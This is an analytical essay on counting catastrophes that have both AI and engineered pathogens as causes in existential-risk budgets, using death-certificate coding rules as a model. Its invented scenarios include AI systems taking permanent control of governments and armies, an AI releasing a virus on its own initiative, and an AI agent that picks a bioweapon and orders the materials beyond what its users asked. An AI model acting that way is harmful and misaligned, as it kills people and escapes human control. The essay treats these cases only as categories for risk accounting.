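# Cause-of-death statistics as a model for assigning AI's share of catastrophic risk

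## The problem of counting a catastrophe with two causes

An existential risk budget is a table that gives a separate probability to each hazard that could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such tables usually have rows for AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war, but some catastrophes would fit more than one row. Suppose a small group wants to kill as many people as it can but lacks the skill to build a weapon. An AI system supplies the design for a new virus, the group makes and releases it, and nearly everyone dies. The virus is the killing agent, the thing that physically kills, but it would not have existed without the AI system. It is therefore unclear whether the catastrophe belongs in the AI row or the pathogen row.

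A joint catastrophe is one that both AI and a pathogen helped cause. People drawing up a risk budget can count it under AI, under pathogens, under both (which counts it twice in the total), or split it between them. Their choice changes the figure reported for AI but not the facts of the case. Health statisticians have long faced the same choice, because many deaths have several causes, and they have adopted several conventions that give different answers.

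### Ord's table

The best-known risk budget comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020) he gave his best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years.

| Source | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making | 1 in 50 |
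| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord intended the table for setting priorities. If one hazard carries a hundred times the risk of another, it should probably get more effort, and the total depends heavily on the few largest rows. *Total existential risk*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that this use assumes all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. On that assumption, hazards differ only in probability and can be compared by how much each contributes to the total. This works only if each catastrophe is counted once. AI and engineered pandemics, the two largest named rows, also seem the most likely to overlap.

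The rows of Ord's table sum to about 19 percent, while his total of 1 in 6 is just under 17. Treating the risks as independent lowers the sum to about 18 percent, because simple addition double-counts centuries in which two of the disasters would have struck. Rounding can explain the remaining gap, and Ord warned that any of his numbers could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3. But the correction for independence only addresses overlap between separate disasters, not how to count a single disaster with two causes.

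In a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord restated four of his estimates (1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics, 1 in 10 for unaligned AI) and said that none had moved far. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw many changes for pandemics and AI but no clear overall direction. His total also seems unchanged, since an undated interview page from The Generalist still gives it as roughly one in six.

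The same talk shows where he files a joint catastrophe. Ord took up the danger that language models will make it easier for bad actors to engineer and release a pathogen, and he took it up under pandemics. His reason was that biotechnology was already spreading to people with fewer skills and more basic laboratories, so that AI would speed up an existing trend without changing the kind of risk. The wording of the 2020 table points the same way. "Unaligned" AI is, roughly, AI that pursues goals at odds with human values, and the book concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future. Deliberate misuse of very powerful AI comes up in the book as a further threat, but it has no row. It's hard to say whether Ord meant the 1 in 10 to include any of it. (He also has a separate notion, the existential risk factor, for things that raise the chance of a catastrophe without being one themselves.)

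Others classify the same event differently. In The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh lists an AI system that designs and releases a bioweapon, and a nuclear war set off by AI, among the ways AI could end humanity. One could instead count such cases entirely under the weapons that already exist.

*Extinction of the human species* (2025), Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's peer-reviewed survey of the field, lists AI that speeds up bioscience as one of three AI pathways to global catastrophe, but covers engineered pathogens and Ord's 1 in 30 estimate in its section on biological agents. ÓhÉigeartaigh tentatively suggests that the most plausible biological scenarios for full extinction may be ones in which pathogens combine with other factors, though he puts no number on this. If he is right, joint catastrophes could make up much of what a budget has to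 count.

### What forecasters were asked

Forecasting questions define the rule about as loosely. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts and practised forecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A footnote defines this outcome as the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI "a proximate cause". That wording allows a virus to be another proximate cause. "Proximate" usually means close to the end of a causal chain, and in the opening example people come between the AI system's design and the first infection, so two careful forecasters could agree about everything that would happen and still disagree about whether it counts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which summarises a survey about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth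 of humanity within five years, is no more precise. It describes the AI catastrophes in one place as "directly caused by AI" and elsewhere as "AI-related", which sounds much broader. The median expert attributed 67 percent of all such risk this century to AI assuming rapid AI progress, and roughly 30 percent assuming slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise. Part of this disagreement is about the future, but part may well be about which catastrophes to count as caused by AI.

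The institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants. The organisers put the questions about catastrophic pathogens in a separate survey because they feared that open discussion would spread dangerous information. In the main tournament they asked about particular routes, such as laboratory escapes and the use of bioweapons by states or by non-state actors. On the separate survey, the biorisk experts and the superforecasters (people with a strong record in short-range forecasting) gave medians of about 1 percent and 0.012 percent, respectively, for extinction by 2100. Yet the two groups were fairly close on the particular routes. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, suggested that one or both groups might not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Or the experts might have had in mind a route that nobody had asked about,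 such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose. The organisers defined non-state actors as individuals, groups and organisations without official ties to a state, and it isn't obvious that an AI system is any of those. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, so the mismatch between the overall and route estimates may be partly noise, but even if it is, the list of routes had no clear place for a deliberate release by an AI system.

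### Ten thousand imagined centuries

In real forecasts, it is hard to tell disagreements about the world from disagreements about counting. The example below uses 10,000 imagined runs of the next century and assumes that everyone knows exactly what happened in each, so they can disagree only about counting. **All the figures are invented** and don't represent anyone's estimate. In 9,000 of the runs, there is no existential catastrophe. The other 1,000 divide as follows.

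| | No engineered pathogen | Engineered pathogen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributed | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| AI did not contribute | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

*Invented figures: runs that end in existential catastrophe, out of 10,000.*

In the 300 runs, an AI system might permanently take control of governments and armies, with no disease involved. In the 100, a state laboratory might build a virus without any help from AI and accidentally release it. The 200 cover everything else, such as nuclear war. AI "contributed" only if it made some causal difference. If the terrorists only used it to check the spelling in their manifesto, that run doesn't count in the AI row.

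In 150 of the 400 joint catastrophes, an AI system acts on its own initiative and uses a virus to kill people or remove them from its path. In the other 250, people set out to kill and use AI to make the pathogen. The first comparisons are simpler if we assume that both factors were necessary in all 400, so that there would have been no catastrophe without the AI and none without the pathogen. This is a strong assumption, because an AI system bent on killing everyone might have found another weapon if it had no virus.

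The budget's total is 1,000 runs in 10,000, or 10 percent. Counting every joint catastrophe under pathogens gives AI 300 runs, or a 3 percent risk, and pathogens 5 percent. Counting them all under AI gives AI 700 runs, or 7 percent, and pathogens 1 percent. The counting rule alone therefore changes AI's figure by a factor of more than 2 and the pathogen figure by a factor of 5, which is in the same range as the factor of 3 that Ord allowed for his own uncertainty. More evidence can reduce Ord's kind of uncertainty, but it can't reduce this difference, because in this example all the evidence is already known.

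AI's share of the total is 30 percent under one counting rule and 70 percent under the other. These figures are very close to the shares that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for slow and rapid AI progress. The match is a coincidence of round numbers, but it illustrates that a different counting rule can change AI's share about as much as the experts' estimates changed between a world where AI is a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans.

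The example arguably assumes a large share of joint catastrophes. Ord's table is less sensitive to how they are classified, at least in its AI row. Suppose AI had helped to make every pandemic in his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics, and all of that risk were moved to the AI row. The AI row would rise from 10 percent to about 13, well within his margin of error, while the pandemic row would fall to zero. Moving risk from one row to another always changes the smaller row by a larger proportion, so a body that funds biosecurity has more reason to care about how joint catastrophes are classified than one that funds AI safety.

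Readers can make the same sort of mistake with published forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports figures from a new forecasting project that put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent. Subtracting leaves at least 3.5 points for catastrophes outside the AI figure, which readers may take as the whole risk from viruses, bombs and asteroids. If the AI figure includes joint cases, the risk of a catastrophe in which pathogens play a part could be much larger than the remainder suggests. In the invented table, the same subtraction, 1,000 less 700, leaves 300 runs without AI, though an engineered pathogen had a part in 500.

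### Three questions in one phrase

"AI's share of the risk" sounds like one quantity, but it runs together three questions that come apart in the 400 joint catastrophes.

Someone might want to know what started the event. People started it in 250 of the runs, having decided to kill before they looked for tools, and the AI system started it in the other 150. This difference matters for assigning blame and for working out whether the danger comes mainly from AI systems with their own aims or from people who want to kill. It is much less useful for deciding what to do, because the step that is easiest to prevent may not be the first one.

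The catastrophes can also be counted by what would have prevented them. By assumption, removing the AI would have prevented all 400, regardless of who began them. Removing the pathogen would also have prevented all 400. Both statements can be true because either removal would have been enough on its own. A funder choosing between AI safeguards and biosecurity wants these counts, but adding them would not give the total number of catastrophes, because both include the same 400 runs.

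A separate question is how to divide credit for the event. Here a larger share for one cause does mean less for the others, because the shares must add up to one catastrophe. The case for giving half to AI and half to the pathogen is that each was necessary and neither was enough alone. That case looks weaker when other things were necessary too. In the 250 runs, the people's murderous intent was also necessary, and perhaps so was a company that filled an order for DNA without checking it. Knowing more about AI or viruses would not settle whether intent should get a third of the credit, or whether the budget would then need a row for it.

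Health statistics is a natural place to look for help because its practitioners have had to handle these questions separately for real deaths. Take an old man with diabetes who catches influenza, develops pneumonia and dies. A national table of deaths counts him only once, so statisticians look for the condition that began the chain. A researcher who studies diabetes wants to find him even if that table lists him under influenza, so she needs a record of every condition on the death certificate. A health ministry deciding whether to buy more vaccine wants to know how many deaths like his would be prevented if there were no influenza. Anyone who wants to split the burden of such deaths among several diseases, without counting a death twice, needs a rule for assigning shares.

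The analogy is limited because there are millions of deaths, most of them recorded on certificates, while the entries in a risk budget are guesses about something that has never happened. A convention for counting deaths therefore can't supply the probability of a joint catastrophe. But statisticians fix their rule before the year's deaths come in, whereas someone who picks a filing rule after seeing the invented table can choose to put AI at 3 percent or 7 percent.

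## The underlying-cause rule in death statistics

National death tables normally count each death once, under its underlying cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets the rules for choosing that cause and publishes them with its International Classification of Diseases (ICD). WHO's *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems* (2019), the instruction manual for the tenth revision (ICD-10), defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". For accidents and violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

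WHO uses the underlying cause because it holds that public health gains most from preventing the event that starts the chain, although breaking the chain at any later point would also prevent the death. It accepts that some of the resulting instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but countries must still follow them, because a country that corrects an apparent error on its own makes its figures harder to compare with those of other countries.

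### From certificate to cause

The doctor who certifies a death fills in a form with two parts. Part 1 is for the chain of events that led to death. The condition that directly caused death goes on the top line, and each condition's cause goes on the line below it, so the lowest line used should hold the start of the chain. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. A coder then gives every condition a code and picks the underlying cause in two stages. The coder finds the starting point in steps SP1 to SP8, then checks in steps M1 to M4 whether a special rule replaces it.

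| Step | What the coder does |
|---|---|
| SP1 | If the certificate lists only one condition, takes it |
| SP2 | If the doctor used only one line of Part 1, takes the first condition on it |
| SP3 | If the first condition on the lowest line could have caused everything above it, takes that condition |
| SP4 | If not, looks for chains ending in the first condition on the top line, and takes the start of the first one |
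| SP5 | If there is no such chain, takes the first condition on the top line |
| SP6 | If another condition on the same line, lower down or in Part 2 obviously caused the one chosen so far, takes that instead |
| SP7 | Sets aside vague entries, such as respiratory failure, if the certificate has anything better |
| SP8 | Sets aside conditions unlikely to kill, such as hearing loss, unless they or their treatment led to something serious |
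| M1 | Applies special instructions for particular diseases, including codes that combine two conditions |
| M2 | Replaces a general term with a more specific one for the same condition |
| M3 | If the answer has changed, goes back over SP6, M1 and M2 |
| M4 | Applies the rules for injuries, poisoning, surgery and pregnancy |

The old man with diabetes in the earlier example caught influenza, developed pneumonia and died. If his doctor writes pneumonia on the top line of Part 1, influenza on the line below, and diabetes in Part 2, SP1 and SP2 don't apply, because there are several conditions and Part 1 has two lines filled. At SP3, the coder decides that influenza could have caused the pneumonia, makes influenza the provisional starting point and goes to SP6. The only other candidate is diabetes, but WHO does not accept influenza as due to any other condition, so influenza stays. SP7 and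 SP8 don't change this, because influenza is neither vague nor harmless. At M1, the coder finds a combined code for influenza with pneumonia and uses it. The re-check at M3 turns up nothing new, and M4 doesn't apply because the man died of an ordinary infection. The death therefore enters the national table under influenza.

If the doctor had put diabetes on a third line of Part 1, as the cause of the influenza, the coder would have rejected that link and still chosen influenza. But if nobody had tested the man for influenza, and the doctor had written only "pneumonia due to diabetes", the coder would have chosen diabetes.

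The procedure works less well when two causes act in parallel. In one of WHO's examples, a patient died of pneumonia, and the doctor listed a broken hip and heart failure on the same line as its causes. The hip broke when the patient tripped on a carpet, and the heart failure came from diseased arteries. The starting point is the fall if the doctor wrote the hip first, but the artery disease if the doctor wrote the heart failure first. *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), the coding manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), calls the selection rules "somewhat arbitrary" and tells coders to ask the certifier for clarification whenever they can. A joint catastrophe has the same structure as the pneumonia case if AI and the pathogen count as parallel causes, except that there is no certifier to ask when setting a risk budget.

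The eleventh revision, ICD-11, came into force in 2022, though many countries have yet to adopt it. It kept the definition of the underlying cause and the same basic procedure. The larger change is that coders can now combine codes, so the record of an injury can include separate codes for the intent, the mechanism and the object involved. This preserves more detail about each death, but the main table still lists it under one cause.

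### Injuries and the anthrax letters

If the coder arrives at an injury or a poisoning, in step M4 they replace it with the external cause, meaning the circumstances that led to it. In *Deaths*, a report on American injury deaths in 2001, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2004) give the example of someone who dies of a fractured skull after a car crash. The underlying cause is the crash. They explain that prevention should aim at the crash, since many different events can fracture a skull. Doctors mentioned a head injury in 32 percent of that year's injury deaths, but none of those deaths had a head injury as its underlying cause.

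The code for an external cause of death combines intent and mechanism. Anderson and colleagues count 29,573 firearm deaths in 2001, of which 16,869 were suicides, 11,348 were homicides and 802 were accidents (the rest were police shootings and similar deaths, or deaths of unknown intent). The national ranking of leading causes groups these deaths by intent, so it has rows for accidents, suicide and homicide but none for firearms. Deaths in the same event can be classified differently because of intent. When a hijacked aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania on September 11, statisticians counted the four hijackers as suicides and their victims as homicides.

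An attack with a pathogen is harder to classify because the victims die of a disease that has its own row in the tables, even though a person started the chain of events that led to their deaths. In the autumn of 2001, someone sent letters containing anthrax spores through the US mail. *Comparison of inhalational and cutaneous bioterrorism-related anthrax cases, United States, 2001* lists 22 cases and five deaths, all among people who had inhaled the spores.

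The international rules, read literally, would attribute these deaths to anthrax. Step M4 moves a death to its external cause only if the coder has selected an injury or a poisoning, and ICD-10 classes anthrax as an infection. Anthrax is also on WHO's list of infections that coders must not treat as due to anything else. WHO probably had other diseases in mind when it wrote that list, not anthrax sent by mail. ICD-10 had a code for biological weapons used in war, but no obvious one for a peacetime attack of this kind.

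After September 11, American statisticians added terrorism codes to the ICD framework. *Classification of Death and Injury Resulting from Terrorism* includes a code for biological weapons that names anthrax, cholera and smallpox. CDC's *Deaths from Terrorism in the United States* lists this code beside those for firearms, aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. Deaths under all of these codes count as homicides in the national tables, except those of the terrorists themselves. When Anderson and colleagues sort deaths by mechanism, they put biological weapons under poisoning. This scheme therefore classifies a deliberate release primarily as a killing by people, with the pathogen as the weapon.

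It is less clear whether the five anthrax deaths received that code. Anderson and colleagues count 2,922 terrorist homicides among US residents in 2001 and attribute all of them to September 11. This suggests that the anthrax deaths were coded as something else, perhaps ordinary homicide or anthrax itself. But they compiled those tables to describe the September attacks and may have left out other terrorism. The code is therefore good evidence of how American statisticians thought such a death should be counted, but only weak evidence of how these five were.

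WHO accepts some chains that run from violence to infection. In one of its examples, a fist fight ruptures someone's spleen, a blood transfusion during treatment passes on HIV, and seven years after the fight the patient dies of pneumocystosis, a lung infection common in people with weak immune systems. The provisional starting point is the assault. So the rules treat only some infections as starting points, and the choice of which ones needs explaining.

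### When a later or earlier cause takes precedence

Tuberculosis in people with HIV is the best-known case. The tuberculosis bacterium kills the patient, who may have carried it for years before HIV weakened the immune system enough for it to spread. WHO treats HIV as the obvious cause. If the doctor mentions HIV disease anywhere on the certificate, even in Part 2, the coder files the death under HIV rather than tuberculosis.

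HIV can also replace an earlier condition as the underlying cause. In another WHO example, a patient born with haemophilia catches HIV from a blood transfusion and dies of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer. Step SP3 selects haemophilia as the starting point because it led to the transfusion and everything that followed, but a special instruction at step M1 reassigns the death to HIV. A rule based only on what began the chain would have kept haemophilia.

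By contrast, WHO doesn't accept cholera, plague, measles or influenza as due to HIV or to anything else, presumably because health ministries need to see every such death as a possible sign of an outbreak. In the United States, CDC tells coders to treat a long list of infections, including cholera, as direct consequences of HIV disease wherever a doctor reports it. The same death would therefore count as a cholera death under WHO's manual and an HIV death under CDC's, and biology can't explain the difference. WHO acknowledges that coders may have to reject a medically sound link because a later step in the sequence matters more for public health.

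Such considerations can produce a new rule quickly, as they did for COVID-19. In April 2020, WHO told certifiers not to attribute a COVID-19 death to another disease, such as cancer, and to count it independently of earlier conditions that might have made the infection severe. WHO excluded deaths with a clear and unrelated cause, such as a car crash. Heart disease or cancer may have made people more vulnerable to the coronavirus, much as HIV makes them more vulnerable to tuberculosis, but here WHO attributed the death to the new infection. It was tracking an epidemic and needed to know how many people the virus was killing, including those who were already ill.

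Even with precedence settled, a table of deaths adds up only if its rows don't overlap. The Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle coordinates, assigns each death to exactly one cause. Its researchers estimate deaths in countries with good records and in countries with hardly any, and they adjust the separate estimates for each cause so that they add up to the total number of deaths. The study also counts tuberculosis deaths in people with HIV as HIV deaths.

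Some certificates state a cause that can't be an underlying cause, such as heart failure or old age. The researchers call these garbage codes and reassign the deaths to plausible underlying causes, using statistical models, other records and sometimes fixed proportions. The 2023 round of the study, published in 2025, keeps this general approach.

A risk budget's total is meaningful only if its rows exclude one another in the same way. The budget may also need something like reassignment. The biorisk experts' answers about particular routes left part of their extinction estimate unexplained. Someone could spread that part over those routes or over AI, but the result would depend on a guess about what the experts had in mind. Health researchers can at least check their guesses against better-documented deaths.

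### Where the chain stops

Almost any chain of causes can be traced back further than the death certificate goes. The man who tripped on the carpet may have been drunk, and he may have been drinking because he had lost his job. Statisticians have to stop somewhere, and where they stop makes a large difference to the counts, as it does with smoking.

Smoking causes many deaths but is not normally recorded as the underlying cause. ICD-10 has codes for disorders due to tobacco, but WHO instructs coders not to use them if they know which disease resulted. Coders also may not accept a cancer as due to anything else, except for certain cancers in people with HIV. If a doctor writes "lung cancer due to smoking", coders therefore record lung cancer as the underlying cause. Researchers have to estimate the toll of smoking separately, by calculating how many deaths would not have happened without it.

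The rule treats alcohol differently from tobacco. In a CDC example, a certificate lists heart failure on the top line, a brain haemorrhage below it and chronic alcoholism at the bottom, and the underlying cause is chronic alcoholism. The death is traced back one step further for drinkers than for smokers. It is hard to find a causal difference that would justify this, since both drinking and smoking are habits that can kill through other diseases many years later.

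The search for an underlying cause also stops at suicide. WHO doesn't accept suicide as due to any other cause, so a suicide by someone with severe depression counts as a suicide. WHO accepts an accident as due to another condition only in a few listed cases, such as a fall due to weak bones. These limits keep external causes from being replaced in the statistics by the medical and personal histories behind them, but they also leave out histories that someone working on prevention might want to know.

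### Assailant, HIV or smoking

An AI system that helps cause a catastrophe could resemble an assailant, HIV or smoking, and each comparison leads to a different way of classifying the system's role.

The AI system most resembles an assailant in the 150 invented runs where it acts on its own initiative, and the virus is then like a gunman's bullet. Homicide statistics don't trace a murder back to the murderer's upbringing. Similarly, a budget that traced the cause back to the company that trained the system, or to the government that failed to regulate it, would soon have no AI row left. The comparison with an assailant assumes that the system chose its course in some sense. If it released the virus through a malfunction, an accident would be the better comparison, though the external cause would still be the AI system's behaviour and not the virus.

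The comparison with HIV fits better in the 250 attacks by people using AI. These people already wanted to kill, and the biological knowledge was already available. Their lack of skill had protected everyone else. AI removed that protection, much as HIV removes a patient's defence against a bacterium already in the body. If AI gets the precedence that HIV gets over tuberculosis, all 400 joint catastrophes go in the AI row.

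There are two problems with this. First, HIV can lead to tuberculosis without anyone deciding anything, whereas the attackers in the 250 runs decided to kill, sought help and then released a virus. Second, WHO gave HIV precedence because that suited public health purposes. A biosecurity agency could instead cite cholera or COVID-19, also respectable precedents from the same rules, to claim every catastrophe involving a pathogen, whatever made it possible.

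Smoking is the better comparison for people who see AI as a background factor that makes many kinds of disaster more likely. Ord discusses AI-assisted attacks under pandemics for a similar reason, and the comparison also suits the forecasters who expected AI to be involved in every route to catastrophe. If they are right, a row for AI might eventually be about as uninformative as a row for electricity. On this view, the budget would leave AI out of its rows for pandemics and war, and a separate estimate would cover AI's effect on those risks.

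In the invented table, everyone knows which catastrophes AI contributed to, which makes AI look less like smoking than it would in practice. Doctors usually can't tell whether a particular smoker would have developed lung cancer anyway, and forecasters are in a similar position with future attacks. But smoking doesn't have aims, so it is a poor comparison for the 150 runs, however uncertain the forecasts are.

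AI probably has no single counterpart in death statistics. When AI starts the attack, its counterpart seems clearly to be the assailant. In the 250 human attacks, I would not expect an injury coder to choose any of the three.

The closest match there may be the weapon's supplier. Homicide codes record that a killer used a gun but not who supplied it.

### The rule applied to the invented table

Classifying the 1,000 invented catastrophes by what began them assigns 450 to AI. These are the 300 AI catastrophes that involved no pathogen and the 150 in which an AI system used a virus. Pathogens get 350 if the 250 attacks by people using AI are counted there along with the 100 laboratory accidents. The remaining 200 stay under other causes. Classifying by what killed people instead puts every catastrophe involving both AI and a pathogen under pathogens, which again leaves AI with 300.

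| Filing rule | AI | Pathogens | Attacks by people using AI | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By killing agent | 30% | 50% | no row | 20% |
| By what began the event, human attacks under pathogens | 45% | 35% | no row | 20% |
| By what began the event, human attacks under AI | 70% | 10% | no row | 20% |
| By what began the event, human attacks in their own row | 45% | 10% | 25% | 20% |

*Invented figures: shares of the 1,000 runs that end in existential catastrophe.*

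The 45 percent figure is closer to the injury rule than the 30 percent figure is. Filing by killing agent is like filing a car-crash death under skull fractures. It gives the same answer whether an AI system, a terrorist or a careless technician released the virus, even though those are very different things to prevent. The killing-agent rule is also hard to apply to the 300 runs in the AI row, because a system that permanently takes control of governments and armies could destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone, and then there may be no killing agent to file by.

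Read literally, ICD-10 gives the killing-agent rule some support, because a coder following it would file a deliberate anthrax infection under the disease. But those rules were written for ordinary infections. When American statisticians had to plan for deliberate infections, they gave the attack priority over the pathogen.

Their approach doesn't settle how to classify the 250 human attacks, though, because people began them, not AI or a pathogen. Under the American scheme these would be homicides with a biological weapon, and the code would not show the AI system's part. A budget with rows for AI, pathogens and nuclear war has no row for homicide, so the attacks have to go under something that came later in the chain. Pathogens are a reasonable choice, since the homicide code at least includes the weapon, but the pathogen row then mixes events that began with a pathogen and events that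 used one. Giving AI the same precedence as HIV would avoid that, but it would raise AI's share from 45 percent to 70.

A separate row for human attacks would follow the injury rule most closely. It would probably have to include some of the 200 other catastrophes, since people also start nuclear wars. It would cut the pathogen row to 10 percent, which could badly mislead anyone deciding how much to spend on vaccines, because an engineered pathogen was involved in half of all the catastrophes.

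## Recording every cause of a death

Ordinary death tables can mislead in the same way as that pathogen row, because a researcher who looks under diabetes won't find the old man who caught influenza. But several countries, including the United States, Italy and Brazil, keep the codes for every condition on the certificate. Statisticians call this multiple-cause data.

With multiple-cause data, the researcher can count every certificate that mentions diabetes. The old man's death then counts once each under diabetes, influenza and pneumonia. The counts for all conditions add up to more than the number of deaths because one certificate can mention several conditions.

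A single code can leave out many of the conditions on a death certificate. Frova, Grippo and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-morbidity and frailty at death*, reproduce the record of an Italian in their early nineties whose certificate listed eleven conditions, including dementia, diabetes, kidney disease and Parkinson's disease. The underlying-cause table puts this person under "other" diseases of the brain's blood vessels. Frova and colleagues also sorted Italian deaths in 2014 at age 50 and over and found that, roughly speaking, more than one disease process contributed to over 40 percent of deaths even in the youngest groups, and to over 60 percent among people in their eighties.

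### Overdoses and sepsis

American overdose statistics depend on multiple-cause data. The underlying cause of an overdose death is the poisoning, and its code gives little information about which drugs the person took. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (Garnett and Miniño, 2026) therefore uses the underlying cause to identify the deaths and the other codes to identify the drugs.

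| Drug on the certificate | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all overdose deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Any opioid | 54,045 | 68% |
| Psychostimulants such as methamphetamine | 28,722 | 36% |
| Cocaine | 21,945 | 28% |
| Sum of the three rows | 104,712 | 132% |
| Actual overdose deaths | 79,384 | 100% |

Someone who died after taking fentanyl and cocaine is counted in two of these rows. A death involving all three groups adds two to the surplus of 25,328, and a death involving none of them, perhaps from a sedative, reduces it by one, so the surplus isn't the number of people who took several drugs.

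Finding the overlap requires going back to the individual records. CDC did this for stimulants in *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Stimulants*, which covers January 2021 to June 2024. Of all overdose deaths, 59.0 percent involved stimulants, 43.1 percent with opioids and 15.9 percent without. These two groups and the 41 percent of deaths that involved no stimulants add up to 100 percent. Separating the groups also makes it possible to compare them, which a list of mentions would not. Two-thirds of the people who died from stimulants without opioids were 45 or older, compared with 44 percent of those who had taken both. The people who died without opioids also more often had a history of heart or circulatory disease.

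Sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, is a harder case because it comes in the middle of the chain. Rudd, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2017*, call it "inherently an intermediate cause", since an infection always comes first and something else may have led to the infection. The Global Burden of Disease researchers therefore treat sepsis as another garbage code, and it has no row of its own in their main table.

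If sepsis had its own row in the main table, the row would be very large. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) uses multiple-cause records to estimate how often sepsis accompanies each underlying cause, then multiplies those fractions by the Global Burden of Disease figures for each cause. It estimates that there were 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, or 31.5 percent of all deaths. In 15.5 million of these, the underlying cause was an infection, most often COVID-19. The other 5.81 million had underlying causes such as cancer, cirrhosis or, most commonly, stroke. If a stroke patient developed pneumonia in hospital and then died of sepsis, the main table would show only the stroke.

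In the 250 hypothetical attacks by people using AI, the AI system is an intermediate cause, much like sepsis. People start the attack, the AI system designs the virus, and the virus kills the victims. A rule that counts only the first cause or only the final one would therefore leave out the AI system.

### Sorting deaths by mechanism and intent

Counting mentions finds every case but gives up a total that adds. Injury statisticians have a way to keep both. In 1996, American specialists were discussing a draft of what became the standard injury table, which *Revised Framework of External Cause of Injury (E code) Groupings* describes. It sorts each death by mechanism, such as a firearm or a fall, and by intent. An external-cause code already combines the two, so each code belongs in exactly one cell. A few cells from the *External Cause of Injury Mortality Matrix for ICD-10*, with the drug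 codes that Garnett and Miniño use, look like this:

| Mechanism | Accident | Suicide | Homicide | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | W32–W34 | X72–X74 | X93–X95 | Y22–Y24 |
| Fall | W00–W19 | X80 | Y01 | Y30 |
| Drug poisoning | X40–X44 | X60–X64 | X85 | Y10–Y14 |

*ICD-10 codes in each cell, leaving out terrorism, police action and war.*

The firearm row adds up to all firearm deaths, and the suicide column adds up to all suicides. A suicide with a firearm counts towards both totals but occupies only one cell, so the table still adds up to the number of injury deaths. CDC counted 246,041 injury deaths in 2019, including 173,040 accidents, 47,511 suicides, 19,141 homicides and 5,683 deaths of undetermined intent.

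A death from fentanyl and cocaine, which counted twice in the list of drugs, occupies one cell in the two-way table because both are drug poisoning. Each death fits in a single cell only if the categories on each axis exclude one another. If a man takes an overdose and then falls from a bridge, a coder still has to choose which to record as the mechanism. The table therefore relies on the underlying-cause rule to select one external cause, and then records two facts about that cause instead of one.

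### AI's role and the killing agent

The same method works for the 1,000 invented catastrophes. One axis can record whether AI had no part in the event, served as a tool for people, or started the event itself. The other can record the killing agent, if there was one.

| AI's role | Engineered pathogen | Another agent, or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Tool | 250 | 0 | 250 |
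| Initiator | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

*Invented figures: runs that end in existential catastrophe, out of 10,000.*

AI contributed to 700 catastrophes (70 percent) and pathogens to 500 (50 percent). These shares add up to 120 percent because both include the 400 joint catastrophes, though each catastrophe appears in only one cell of the table. A biosecurity agency can total the pathogen column and an AI safety funder can add the tool and initiator rows, and both can count the joint catastrophes.

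A reader can calculate all the shares that the earlier filing rules produced from these cells, but can't recover the cells from a budget that only assigns AI 45 percent. The table also has a cell for an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen, which has no clear place in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 questions.

The extra detail makes the table harder to fill in. Ord gave one estimate for each hazard, but this table needs six for AI and pathogens alone. Recording whether the event was deliberate would double that number. Injury statisticians can count records, but forecasters would have to guess each figure, and they may have little basis for the finer distinctions.

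It can also be unclear whether an AI was a tool or the initiator. Suppose terrorists tell an AI agent to plan a bombing, and the agent decides on its own that a virus would kill more people and orders the materials. The terrorists began the attack but didn't choose the weapon. Injury statisticians face a similar problem when they can't tell an accidental overdose from a suicide, and they put the death in the undetermined column. A risk table might also need an undetermined row, or one for cases in which both people and AI made the important decisions.

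*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of AI catastrophe along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether one AI system or several cause it, and whether it comes from humans, AI or a combination. The "combination" label is meant for such mixed cases, but none of the six gets it in the summary table. Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are listed as coming from "humans", although Chin's example is a malicious person who uses an AI design tool to make a pathogen. Sudden loss of control is listed as coming from "AI", and Chin's example also involves bioweapons, this time made by an AI system. Someone who wanted to find every catastrophe involving a pathogen would have to look under both labels.

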